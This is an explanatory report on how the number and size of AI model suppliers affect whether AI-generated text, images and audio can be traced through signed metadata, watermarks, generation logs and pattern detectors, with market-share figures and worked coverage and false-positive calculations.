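# How the number of AI model suppliers affects whether AI-generated content can be traced

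## The four ways of tracing AI content, and why it matters who supplies the models

Content provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it was made. People often cannot tell text, images, audio and video made by generative AI from human work, so companies, researchers and governments have been developing ways to attach provenance information to AI output or recover it afterwards. How well these work depends on the techniques and also on how many organisations supply the models, how large each one is, and how many people run a model on their own computer without going through an organisation.

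Suppose someone finds a realistic image of a flooded street and a paragraph about the flood online, both made by AI. What would have to be true for that person to learn that AI made them?

*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes two marks that OpenAI adds to images made with ChatGPT: a signed record in the file's metadata and an invisible pattern in the pixels. OpenAI adds the pattern with SynthID, a system from Google DeepMind. Taking a screenshot removes the signed record, but the pattern may well survive. Anyone can upload an image to a public OpenAI web page to check for both marks. However, a person who comes across the image has to think of trying that page, which at its launch in May 2026 recognised only OpenAI's own output. If the page finds no mark, the result is inconclusive, because people can strip marks. An unmarked image from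 a model run at home would get the same result as a real photograph.

Text is harder to trace because plain characters have nowhere to keep metadata, so any mark has to be in the choice of words. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic announced that future Claude models would write with such a pattern. Readers cannot notice it, but a detector can use it to estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write the text. Someone who comes across the text probably cannot run that detector, because Anthropic limits access to it and takes applications through a form in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The detector can also miss the pattern if the text is short or heavily rewritten, as Anthropic acknowledges and Axios reported in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

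For a stranger to trace a piece of AI content, the organisation that ran the model must have marked it or at least kept a copy. Any mark must still be intact when the content reaches the stranger. A checker must also exist, and the stranger must have permission to use it and know which one to try. Otherwise, the stranger must judge the content by its own features alone.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Union, 2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), explains how to comply. It asks for both signed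 metadata and a watermark on most media, and for only a watermark on plain text.

### Two tasks and four schemes

Attribution means determining from a piece of content whether AI made it or which provider's model made it. A platform that wants to label AI images needs to know only whether AI made them, but someone who wants to complain to the company whose model produced a fake, or sue it, needs to know which company that is. A provider's own mark answers both questions when a checker finds it. When companies share a technique, finding the mark shows that AI made the content but not necessarily whose model did. Google and OpenAI both use SynthID, so OpenAI's page has to establish that a SynthID pattern came from OpenAI in particular.

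*Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) sorts proposals for tracing AI content into four approaches, and the Code's drafters deal with the same four. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 laws, bills and policy documents from the United States and the EU, and found that "watermarking" sometimes meant one technique and sometimes every method of tracing content. This report uses the narrower senses given below.

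Signed metadata is a digitally signed record that travels with a file. The software that makes the image, audio clip or video attaches the record, which identifies the content as AI-generated and often includes the company's name and the time. The company signs the record with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group, and users see it as Content Credentials. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA the only technology that fits the Code's description of signed metadata.

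A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the content itself. A language model usually has several plausible next words and picks among them partly at random. To add a watermark, the provider uses a secret key to bias that choice, so that certain words appear more often than they would by chance. Image watermarks can go into the pixels, or into the random noise from which many image generators start. A detector with the key calculates how likely a pattern that strong would be in content without the watermark. Watermarking needs some freedom of choice in the output. Srinivasan notes that a children's story leaves plenty of room for a pattern, computer code leaves less, and a recital of the Declaration of Independence leaves none. Length matters too, and the Code's drafters exempt text under 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). The provider normally decides who may check for the watermark.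 Providers are cautious about sharing the key because, in most current schemes, anyone who holds the key for finding the pattern can also forge it (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026, *From Forensics to Ecosystems*). A provider can instead let people submit content to a detector on its own servers.

With a generation log, the provider stores a record of what its model produced and later compares suspect items with it, leaving the content itself unchanged. The provider can keep the exact words of text, and fingerprints of images, audio and video, which are compact descriptions that still match after the file is compressed or otherwise altered. Only the provider, and anyone it gives access to, can search the log. Bontcheva and colleagues treat logging as an optional extra that cannot satisfy the law by itself. They name privacy, security, scale and cost as drawbacks, and they require providers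 that keep logs to give users control over what is stored and for how long.

A pattern detector is a classifier that judges content from its features alone. It doesn't need anything to be added or stored when the content is generated, and anyone who has the classifier can try it on content from any source. EU documents call this forensic detection. Its weakness is that developers train models to produce output as close to human work as possible, and, as Susser and colleagues point out, the detector has to rely on whatever imperfections remain. In June 2026, the drafters of the Code judged the method too immature to meet the legal standard, and they let signatories restrict its results to verified experts.

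### What "many suppliers" can mean

People who call the AI market concentrated or fragmented tend to treat four features of supply as one: how many providers there are, how unequal their market shares are, how much output comes from models that anyone can download, and how much of that output people generate on their own machines. Each can change while the others stay the same.

Here, a provider is an organisation that runs a generative model as a service and so controls how output is produced. Fábrega and colleagues also count companies that develop a model without running it for anyone. The number of providers matters most to the person checking the content. If there are three providers, that person can try each one's checking tool, but nobody will try three hundred tools if there is no shared checker.

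Markets with the same number of providers can have very different levels of concentration. A standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. Ten providers with 10% each give 10 × 10² = 1,000, while one provider with 91% and nine with 1% each give 91² + 9 × 1² = 8,290. If nine of the ten providers refuse to add marks, 90% of output is unmarked in the equal market, compared with 9% in the unequal market if the largest provider cooperates.

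Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but a good deal of the output from these models may come from third-party hosts, which are companies that run somebody else's model as a service. A host has servers, customers and control over the software that produces each output, so it could attach a signed record, add a watermark or keep a log just as the developer of a closed model could. Current watermarks require the cooperation of the model's provider, which is not always its developer. Susser and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which both develops and provides models, and Microsoft, which is a provider when it puts OpenAI's models in its products.

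Local inference, where people run a model on hardware they control, has no provider. In a hypothetical market, closed models produce 60 of 100 images and open-weight models produce the other 40, and hosts generate 30 of those 40. The open-weight share is 40%, but only 10 images have no operator who could mark them. If users generated the 30 hosted images on their own computers instead, the open-weight share would stay at 40%, but the number of images that no operator could mark would rise from 10 to 40.

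Open-weight models can also make a market look both concentrated and fragmented. If forty hosts offer the same model, one developer is behind all of that output, but forty operators control its production. A developer that builds a watermark into the model itself might cover all forty, and the Code's drafters encourage developers to help in this way. Otherwise each host has to mark its own output. People who run the model at home can leave out any marking step that the software adds separately. Signed metadata is also difficult to secure there, because a signing key on the user's own computer is hard to keep secret. The Code makes an exception to its key-security rule for this situation.

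### True and false positives

Suppose a platform holds 1,000 paragraphs. One provider's model wrote 100 of them and put a watermark in each. Another 100 came from a model whose operator adds no watermark, and people wrote the remaining 800. The platform runs the first provider's detector on all 1,000. The detector correctly flags 90 of the 100 watermarked paragraphs, so its true positive rate is 90%. It also wrongly flags 9 of the 900 paragraphs without a watermark, so its false positive rate is 1%.

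If the errors fall evenly, eight of those nine paragraphs had human authors. That may be too many when a flag carries a penalty, and Srinivasan doubts that even a 1% rate would be low enough for education or spam filtering. The designer of a watermark detector can set this rate in advance by flagging only patterns that would rarely occur by chance. Builders of pattern detectors have a harder time guaranteeing a rate, because the features that suggest AI may also appear in human writing. For pattern detectors, the two rates also compare AI content with human content, so missing the 100 unmarked AI paragraphs would be an error. The watermark detector was right not to flag them, because they had no watermark.

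AI wrote 200 of the platform's paragraphs and the check found 90, so coverage, the share of AI-generated content with a mark that survives and can be found, is 45%. A perfect detector would raise it to 50%, and only the second operator could raise it further.

According to Axios, Anthropic warns that the detector may flag text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. A teacher who concluded from such a result that the student had not written the essay would be wrong, even though the detector had correctly identified the pattern.

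### Whose cooperation each scheme needs

Suppliers can help with tracing at two points: when a model generates content and when somebody checks it. With signed metadata, the supplier has to attach the record, but anyone with standard software can then verify it without the supplier's help. With a watermark, the supplier has to embed it and then run a detector or share one. A log requires the most from the supplier, which must store its output for as long as anyone might ask about it and answer the queries. A pattern detector needs no help from the supplier at either point.

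A supplier may stop helping at the second moment for ordinary reasons, such as bankruptcy. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore require a signatory that built its own detection tool to hand the tool to the authorities if the company stops offering it without a replacement, so that the authorities can still check old content. The rule does not cover content from companies that never signed.

More suppliers have begun to cooperate. In September 2025 Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three companies, Google, Meta and Amazon, that had deployed imperceptible watermarks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced theirs. Gaps will remain, and writers on the subject disagree about how much they matter. Srinivasan expected watermarking to be useful mainly for content from popular models and of limited use where the stakes are high. Susser and colleagues accept that small providers and self-hosted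 models will escape watermarking, and would rather use watermarks to estimate how much AI content circulates on a platform than to judge single items. Weak signals and occasional errors matter less for such estimates, but the estimates still cover only content from suppliers who add watermarks. For each scheme, it therefore matters which suppliers have to cooperate and what someone can still find out about an image or paragraph when one of them does not.

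## How concentrated model supply is, and how much runs outside any provider

If a few companies produce nearly all AI content, whether it can be traced depends on what those companies decide. It is hard to tell whether production is that concentrated, because each published figure covers only one part of AI use, and the figures differ even on which company is the largest.

The number of companies is the least informative figure, because one company can account for billions of items a week and another for almost none. According to the European Commission, 103 organisations had signed the provider section of the EU's Code of Practice by 18 November 2026. They include OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, but also Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona. Firms that only sell marking tools may sign too.

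### Text

Similarweb, a web analytics company, estimates how visits to AI chatbot websites divide among them. Its spring 2026 figures appear in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (2026). ChatGPT had 53.7% of visits, Google's Gemini 26.7%, Anthropic's Claude nearly 8%, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek 4% and xAI's Grok around 3%. Microsoft's Copilot and the search assistant Perplexity had under 2% each. Squaring the five largest shares and adding them gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

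53.7² + 26.7² + 8² + 4² + 3² = 2,884 + 713 + 64 + 16 + 9 = 3,686

The five shares add up to 95.4%. The remaining 4.6% would add at most 21 points, even if one company had all of it, so the index is about 3,700. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. The same calculation gives about 6,100 for a year earlier, when ChatGPT had 77.6%.

The small chatbots missing from the list therefore hardly affect the index. Use that happens outside these websites could change it a lot. Suppose the visits reflect 70% of all chatbot use. If hundreds of tiny suppliers share the other 30%, every known share shrinks to 0.7 of its size and the index falls to 0.7² × 3,686, or about 1,800. If all of the missing 30% is in ChatGPT's own apps, ChatGPT's share rises to 67.6% and the index to about 5,000. If half of all use is missing, the index could be anywhere between 900 and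 6,100.

Neither extreme is likely, because separate figures cover some of the missing use. Fortune (2026) reported chatbot app market shares from the data firm Apptopia of 45.3% for ChatGPT, 25.2% for Gemini and 15.2% for Grok, up from 1.6% for Grok a year earlier. ChatGPT and Gemini lead on phones as they do on the web, but Grok's share is about five times as large on phones. Assistants built into other products are harder to measure. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) gives the example of Meta AI, which people use inside apps they already have, so counting website visits misses most of its audience.

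The market can look like a monopoly when measured differently. Loupia (2026), in *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA*, reported that ChatGPT accounted for 95% of the visits that AI assistants sent to other websites in August 2026. Gemini accounted for under 3%, although Google claims it has a billion monthly users. These figures count clicks on links, so they are a poor measure of how much text each assistant writes.

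Software also calls models directly, and the best public record of that traffic comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to more than 400 models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) calculates the index for the companies that developed those models. The index is three times as high when it is based on shares of spending rather than shares of tokens, because buyers pay much more per token for the leading closed models.

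OpenRouter's traffic is hard to accept as a representative cross-section of how developers and end users use language models, though the company's own report, *State of AI* (2026), describes it that way. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) point out in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that it leaves out large enterprises with negotiated contracts and the AI companies' own consumer apps, and that programming makes up half of the tokens OpenRouter has classified by use. Token counts are also a poor measure of published text, because they include the models' input as well as their output, and by April 2026 about half of the tokens belonged to requests in which a model called an outside tool.

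Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the tokens used worldwide. Google reported processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026. The estimated world total is 5 to 7 quadrillion a month, which would make Google the largest supplier, with 46% to 64% of all tokens. But Google's count covers all its products and includes a great deal of text that nobody would post.

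| What the figure counts | Largest supplier | Index | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to chatbot websites, spring 2026 | ChatGPT, 53.7% | about 3,700 | The Decoder |
| Chatbot phone apps, early 2026 | ChatGPT, 45.3% | 2,900 to 3,100 | Fortune |
| Visits that chatbots send to other sites, August 2026 | ChatGPT, 95% | over 9,000 | Loupia |
| Tokens through OpenRouter, April 2026 | not given | 1,117 | Borri and colleagues |
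| Spending through OpenRouter, April 2026 | not given | 3,436 | Borri and colleagues |
| Tokens worldwide, May 2026 (estimate) | Google, 46% to 64% | at least 2,100 to 4,100 | Borri and colleagues |

The supply of chatbot text is concentrated by all of these measures except OpenRouter's token count. The website and app figures are probably the best guide to content that ordinary people write with a chatbot and then post, and in both, two companies have at least 70% of the market. These figures go out of date quickly, though. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model version typically loses half its share of OpenRouter revenue within twelve weeks, and that newer versions from rival companies take about four fifths of what it loses.

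### Images, video and voice

Totals are available for the two largest known producers of AI images, but not for all producers combined. In September, JOPR's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* (2026) and Sriram (2026) both reported OpenAI's claim that people make more than 3 billion images a week with its models. Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026) reported that Google's image model, Nano Banana, had made over 50 billion images in the year to May. That averages about 1 billion a week, though Google's current rate may well be higher.

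If nobody else made images, OpenAI would have 75% of the market and Google 25%, for an index of 6,250. If many small suppliers together made another billion images a week, the two shares would fall to 60% and 20% and the index to 4,000. The index would fall below 1,800 only if the small suppliers made about 3.5 billion images a week, almost as many as OpenAI and Google combined. Image generation is therefore probably concentrated. But these totals presumably include drafts that people never publish, and the suppliers' shares of published images could be quite different.

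People who can choose freely among image models spread their use more widely. On Poe, an app that offers many companies' models, the FLUX models from the German company Black Forest Labs accounted for nearly 40% of image generation and Google's Imagen 3 for about 30%, according to Search Engine Journal figures that appear to date from early 2025. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and the open-weight Stable Diffusion had led before that, but both lost about 80% of their share as the number of image models on Poe grew from three to around 25.

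Artificial Analysis' *State of Generative Media Survey Report 2025* (2025), a survey by a firm that tests AI models, found that 74% of respondents used Gemini for images in the third quarter of 2025, followed by OpenAI and then FLUX. Respondents could name several tools, so the 74% figure measures reach and can't go into the index.

The same survey found that Google's Veo was the most popular video model, but it was conducted before OpenAI released Sora 2. fal, a company that hosts other developers' image and video models, counted eight major video releases in ten months and reported that the lead in performance changed hands. fal earns money when customers want access to many models, so it has a reason to stress how quickly the lead changes. Neither source reports what share of videos people make with each model, so there is no basis for calling video supply concentrated or fragmented.

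There is even less evidence on voice. Google said in May 2026 that SynthID had marked tens of thousands of years of audio, along with more than 100 billion images and videos, according to eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026). Google's share of synthetic speech can't be calculated from that figure alone, because it also depends on how much specialist voice companies such as ElevenLabs produce.

### Open-weight models on hosts and on home computers

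In the week of 13 April 2026, open-weight models accounted for 48.4% of tokens, 45.2% of requests and 15.3% of spending on OpenRouter, according to Borri and colleagues. All of this is hosted use, because OpenRouter passes each request to a company that runs the model.

OpenRouter's token figure is a poor guide to open-weight use elsewhere. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens, so its open-weight traffic is only about 1% of the world total. Zhang and colleagues note that its customers are unusually sensitive to price and can switch models easily. Such customers are more likely than most to choose a cheap open-weight model.

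Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts about four substantial companies selling access to closed models and many more developers of open-weight ones, but describes adoption of the open-weight models as "brutally concentrated". If so, a few developers' models produce most open-weight output, and a watermark built into those models could cover most of it. The section "Watermarks in models that anyone can download and run" discusses whether that is possible.

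Download counts are a weak measure of how much people run AI models on their own machines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Those downloads could come from three million people who each tried the model once, or from a few thousand data-centre machines that fetch a new copy whenever they restart. A single download may serve a whole company's customers or sit unused on a disk. With about 120 billion parameters, gpt-oss-120b is too big for most home computers, so many of its downloads probably went to servers.

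Casper and colleagues say that the spread and use of open-weight models are hard to track because nobody runs them centrally. An August 2025 analysis in *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems from a year earlier or less. This gives a rough upper limit on the quality of content made at home, but the amount remains uncertain.

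### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Someone who wants to avoid a watermark can switch to a model whose operator doesn't add one, or run a model on their own computer. How much they lose by switching depends on how much worse the substitute is.

yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, estimated the gap from Artificial Analysis's overall scores for language models. For each open-weight model that beat every earlier one, the analysis finds the first closed model with the same score and counts the months between the two. In June 2026 the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and was 3.4 months behind. The gap had been as wide as 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. In December 2026 the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, also working from Artificial Analysis scores, put the best open-weight model about three months behind.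 Epoch AI (2026) uses its own index and found an average gap of four months between January and late May.

Other tests give longer gaps. In October 2026 Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the test questions were public and eight to ten where they were private. Public questions can end up in training data, so the private tests may be fairer.

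Even a ten-month lag is short for this purpose. A person who wants fifty fake restaurant reviews with no watermark needs only a model that writes believable ones, and closed models could do that more than a year ago. Open-weight models are also cheap. Based on their shares of OpenRouter's tokens and spending, they cost about a fifth as much per token as closed models. The cybersecurity gap matters less here because readers rarely need to trace a software exploit.

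The gap is wider for people who run models at home. The three- and four-month estimates are for the strongest open-weight models, which generally need a data centre, while Epoch AI's estimate for models that run on consumer hardware was up to a year. A large open-weight model run by a hosting service is the better substitute, but the host could add its own mark. All of these estimates are for language models, and the gap for image generators may be different.

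### Which tools people use for harmful content

Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse imagery, according to Casper and colleagues. They cite reports from 2024 and 2025, including one by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down. If the closed services of OpenAI and Google make most AI images, as seems likely, then this material comes largely from outside the companies that dominate AI image generation.

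A user with a copy of the model can switch off any filter supplied with it and can train the model further on new pictures to undo the safeguards built into it. No company sees the requests, and nobody can recall the copies already released.

Hosted services can produce abusive images too. In early 2026 people used Grok, on xAI's own service, to make sexualised images of real people. As the operator, xAI could have marked those images or refused the requests. Sexual deepfakes therefore come from at least two sources, hosted services and models run outside any provider, and a mark that every large company adopted would reach only the images from hosted services.

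Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified to remove safeguards, as well as variants tuned for malicious tasks. Someone who wants to write scam messages can therefore easily find an unrestricted model. The number of models doesn't measure how much people use them, though, and most may have few users. Fraudsters also don't always need a modified model, since they can ask an ordinary chatbot for a polite email from a bank.

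## What a mark, or its absence, shows when only some suppliers mark

Coverage, the share of AI content with a findable mark, mostly determines how much finding a mark, or finding none, should change someone's mind about whether AI made an image or a paragraph.

### Working out coverage

Coverage is a sum over suppliers. For each supplier, take its share of all AI content (s), the fraction of its output that it marks (m), and the probability that the mark survives and the checker finds it (r). Then multiply the three and add up the results:

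C = s₁m₁r₁ + s₂m₂r₂ + s₃m₃r₃ + …

People who run models at home count as one more supplier, usually with an m of zero.

Concentration depends only on market shares, the s terms, so it doesn't determine coverage. In a market where one company has 70% of output and three others have 10% each, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 5,200. If the largest company doesn't mark, coverage cannot exceed 30%. Ten equal suppliers give an index of 1,000, but if nine of them mark, coverage can reach 90%. If the largest company in the first market started marking, the ceiling would rise from 30% to 100%, whereas no single company in the second market can move it by more than ten percentage points.

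The market for chatbot text currently looks more like the first one. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, and businesses that call its models from their own software have to switch the watermark on. Anthropic watermarks text from its current Claude models worldwide, including when customers reach them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google has watermarked text from Gemini's consumer products since 2024.

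Detectors miss a lot of marked text. Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version of Google's text watermark on two small open-weight models. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector found the pattern in 39% of 200-token passages and in 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. OpenAI tested its own watermark, textGrain, in the 24 official EU languages at the same false positive rate, and found it in 69.0% of Spanish texts and 42.2% of Romanian ones. OpenAI has since strengthened the pattern in the languages where detection was weaker.

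The table below applies the formula to these facts. It uses the shares of chatbot website visits from the previous section as a rough stand-in for shares of text. It also assumes that 15% of ChatGPT's text goes to users in the EU, that detectors find half of all marks, and that the remaining chatbots add no marks.

| Supplier | Share of text (s) | Fraction marked (m) | Probability found (r) | Contribution to coverage |
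|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53.7% | 15% | 50% | 4.0% |
| Gemini | 26.7% | 100% | 50% | 13.4% |
| Claude | 8% | 100% | 50% | 4.0% |
| All others | 11.6% | 0% | – | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | about 21% |

Coverage would rise to 44% if OpenAI watermarked ChatGPT's text everywhere, but it would rise by less than six percentage points if all the other chatbots started marking instead.

The 15% is a guess, and outsiders cannot replace it with a real figure. They also cannot check the 100% entries, because text with few plausible next words carries little or no pattern. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no provider discloses how much of its output it leaves unmarked for that reason.

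The value of r also depends on who is checking. OpenAI gives approved research and academic institutions access to its text detector. Anthropic's list is longer and includes regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers and some business customers. No shared detector covers several companies. A newspaper with access only to Anthropic's detector would have coverage of 4%, and a reader without access to any detector has zero coverage of text.

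### When the checker finds nothing

Suppose AI made 300 of 1,000 posts, people made the other 700, and a checker never flags human work. At 90% coverage, the checker finds marks on 270 posts. Of the 730 posts without a mark, 30 are AI-made, so an unmarked post has about a 4% chance of being AI-made. At 50% coverage, 150 of the 850 unmarked posts are AI-made, and the chance rises to about 18%.

In general, if p is the share of AI content in the pool, the probability that an unmarked item is AI-made is

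p(1 − C) / (p(1 − C) + (1 − p))

The numerator is the AI content that the checker missed, and the denominator adds all the human content. Equivalently, finding no mark multiplies the odds that AI made the item by 1 − C. The odds fall to a tenth of their previous value at 90% coverage, but only to four-fifths at 20% coverage.

| AI share of the pool | Chance that an unmarked item is AI-made, at 20% coverage | At 50% coverage | At 90% coverage |
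|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 4% |
| 70% | 65% | 54% | 19% |

The bottom row matters if AI content keeps growing. On a platform where AI makes 70% of posts, nearly one in five unmarked posts is AI-made even when coverage is 90%.

A negative result from a single company's detector is much weaker evidence than the table suggests, because only that company's contribution counts. Anthropic explains that its key cannot show whether a text came from another company's AI or from a person. Claude's contribution in the earlier table is 4%, so a negative result from Anthropic's detector lowers the chance that AI wrote a post only from 30% to 29%.

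OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that content without a detected mark may still have come from their models, for instance because it predates the marks or came from a product that doesn't add them.

Readers may not take in such warnings. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. When participants saw labels on some of the AI-generated content, they rated the unlabelled content as more authentic. This is the right direction, because a missing mark lowers the chance that content is AI-generated, but the size of the change should depend on coverage. The chance should fall from 30% to 4% at 90% coverage but only to 26% at 20% coverage, and someone scrolling through a feed cannot tell which applies.

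### When the checker finds a mark

If the checker never flags human work, every mark it finds is genuine, whether coverage is 90% or 2%. Lower coverage only means it finds fewer marks. Real detectors sometimes flag human work, so coverage has to be well above the false positive rate for a flag to be reliable.

With the same 1,000 posts and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags about 7 of the 700 human posts. At 50% coverage it also finds 150 marked AI posts, so about 96% of the posts it flags are AI-generated. At 10% coverage it finds 30, and that share falls to 81%. At 2% coverage it finds only 6, fewer than the human posts it flags by mistake. Accidental flags on unmarked AI posts change these figures only slightly. A supplier with a tiny market share therefore needs a far stricter detector than a large one for its flags to be reliable in a mixed pool.

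The advertised 1% may also be wrong. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, point out that many schemes guarantee the rate only as an average over all the secret keys a provider might have drawn, but a provider draws one key and uses it on everything. In their illustration, 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, so the average is 1%, but a provider with a bad key has a false-positive rate of 10%.

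Other schemes, including the version of SynthID for text that Google probably uses, set their threshold by running the detector on a sample of unmarked content. This works as long as later content resembles the sample. Dao and colleagues calibrated the SynthID detector on 10,000 passages of web text, separately for each of 1,000 keys. Every key kept the false positive rate close to the 1% target on more web text of the same kind. But every key missed that target on Python code, where the average key flagged over a third of unmarked files.

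Errors on that scale make a found mark weak evidence that AI wrote the file. Suppose AI wrote 300 of 1,000 code files, half of those carry the watermark, and the detector catches all 150. It also flags a third of the 850 files without a watermark, about 50 by AI and 233 by people. AI therefore wrote 200 of the 433 flagged files, or 46%, compared with 30% of all the files.

Setting the threshold on code instead of web text would reduce false alarms, but the detector would then find very little watermarked code. Nemecek and colleagues measured how well the detector separates watermarked from ordinary code and got scores of 0.55 and 0.57 on their two models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Much of the code was identical with and without the watermark.

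For schemes whose false-positive rate follows from a formula, Dao and colleagues recommend a much stricter cut-off. To promise a rate of 1%, the detector would flag only patterns with a 0.0025% or lower probability of arising by chance. With that cut-off, no key they tested had a false-positive rate above 1.5% on any dataset. On texts of 1,000 tokens, most schemes missed few additional marks, though detection of one text watermark fell from 99.4% to 89.4%. The loss in detection is greater for shorter texts. A stricter cut-off makes a found mark more reliable, but it also lowers r, so a missing mark becomes less informative. This approach does not work for the sample-calibrated SynthID detector, which has no such formula.

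### Coverage of the content somebody cares about

Marks can be detectable in most AI content but in little of the content under investigation. OpenAI's tests suggest that a fact-checker working in Romanian misses more marks than one working in Spanish. A restaurant review may be too short to carry a usable pattern.

The biggest difference comes from people who don't want a mark. If a fraction d of them move to tools that add none, and the rest carry on as before, coverage of their content falls to

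C(1 − d)

In the first section's example market, one provider has 91% of output and nine others have 1% each. If the large provider marks everything, the marks always survive, and the other nine add none, coverage is 91%. Now suppose that 2% of users want no mark, and half of those who use the large provider switch to a small one. Overall coverage falls to 90% and the index barely changes, but coverage of content from the users who want no mark falls to about 45%. If 80% switch, it falls to 18%.

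A moderator who applies the market-wide marking rate of 90% to a suspicious batch will then greatly underestimate the chance that an unmarked image is AI-made. Suppose AI images make up 30% of the batch, the people in that 2% made all of them, and 80% of those people switched to suppliers that don't mark. An unmarked image in the batch has a 26% chance of being AI-made, but the moderator would calculate 4%.

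A concentrated market offers no protection here, because everyone who wants an unmarked tool can use the same one. The formula also slightly overstates how much can be traced, since people who stay with the marking provider but want no mark can take a screenshot of an image or have another model reword a paragraph, which lowers r as well. For synthetic child abuse imagery, which comes mostly from modified open-weight models, d is close to 1. When people share AI-made pictures with no intention of hiding anything, d is near zero and the market-wide figure is a fair guide.

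In practice, d depends on how many users leave a supplier because it marks its output. The section "What makes suppliers mark their output: competition, agreement and law" covers this question.

### Measuring a whole platform instead of judging single items

Susser and colleagues prefer using watermarks to measure the share of AI content on a platform. They compare this to wastewater testing, which tracks how much disease is in a town without diagnosing any one resident. A pattern too faint to prove anything about one essay becomes measurable across thousands. A university could learn how much of its students' work involves AI and change how it sets assignments, and a music service could learn what share of each genre is synthetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists watermarks and metadata among the tools that help researchers track the spread of AI content.

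Their second argument concerns d. A student who faces a penalty has a reason to reword the essay, but no student gains much by rewording an essay that only counts toward a campus-wide average. This is plausible as long as students believe the university will use the detector only to compute the average. An ordinary watermark can't assure them of that, because the detector that produces the average can also test a single essay.

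The argument also relies on a market with few providers. Susser and colleagues expect that persuading a handful of large companies would put watermarks on a large share of AI content, leaving only "trace amounts" from models that people run themselves. They give no figures for either claim. The previous section's evidence supports the first claim for text, but because the market is so concentrated, one large company's decision to mark only in the EU leaves most of the text unmarked.

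Using an ordinary detector to estimate the share of marked posts also brings back the problem of false positives. Suppose a platform tests a million posts and the detector flags 3% of them. If the false positive rate is 1%, about 2% of the posts carry the mark. If the rate on this platform is really 2%, only about 1% do. Testing more posts doesn't correct the estimate, because the assumed false positive rate is off by the same amount in every batch. Susser and colleagues consider watermark detection largely calibrated by construction, since the provider controls both the marking and the detection. The results on Python code make that hard to accept for detectors that depend on a calibration sample.

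Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, designed a watermark that works only for averages. They borrowed the idea from an old survey technique for sensitive questions, such as whether someone has used illegal drugs. Each respondent uses a random device to decide whether to answer truthfully, so no single answer reveals whether that person has used drugs. The researcher knows the odds of the device and can use them to estimate the true share of respondents who have.

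In one watermarking scheme, a secret key assigns every possible text a colour, green or red, with even odds. If the model writes a green text, the user gets it. If the text is red, the user gets it with probability e^(−ε), and otherwise the model writes another. The privacy setting ε (epsilon) controls how often red texts are accepted, which is about 37% of the time when ε is 1. At that setting, about 73% of marked text is green, compared with half of human text and other companies' AI text.

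Anyone with the key can then estimate the marked share λ from the share of green texts, H:

λ = (H − 0.5) / (0.73 − 0.5)

If 1,139 of 2,000 texts are green, H is 56.95% and λ, the share of texts that carry the mark, is about 30%. For any one of those texts, a green result raises the chance that it is marked from 30% to about 39%, and a red result lowers it to about 19%. A single green result is therefore too little evidence for a university to punish a student.

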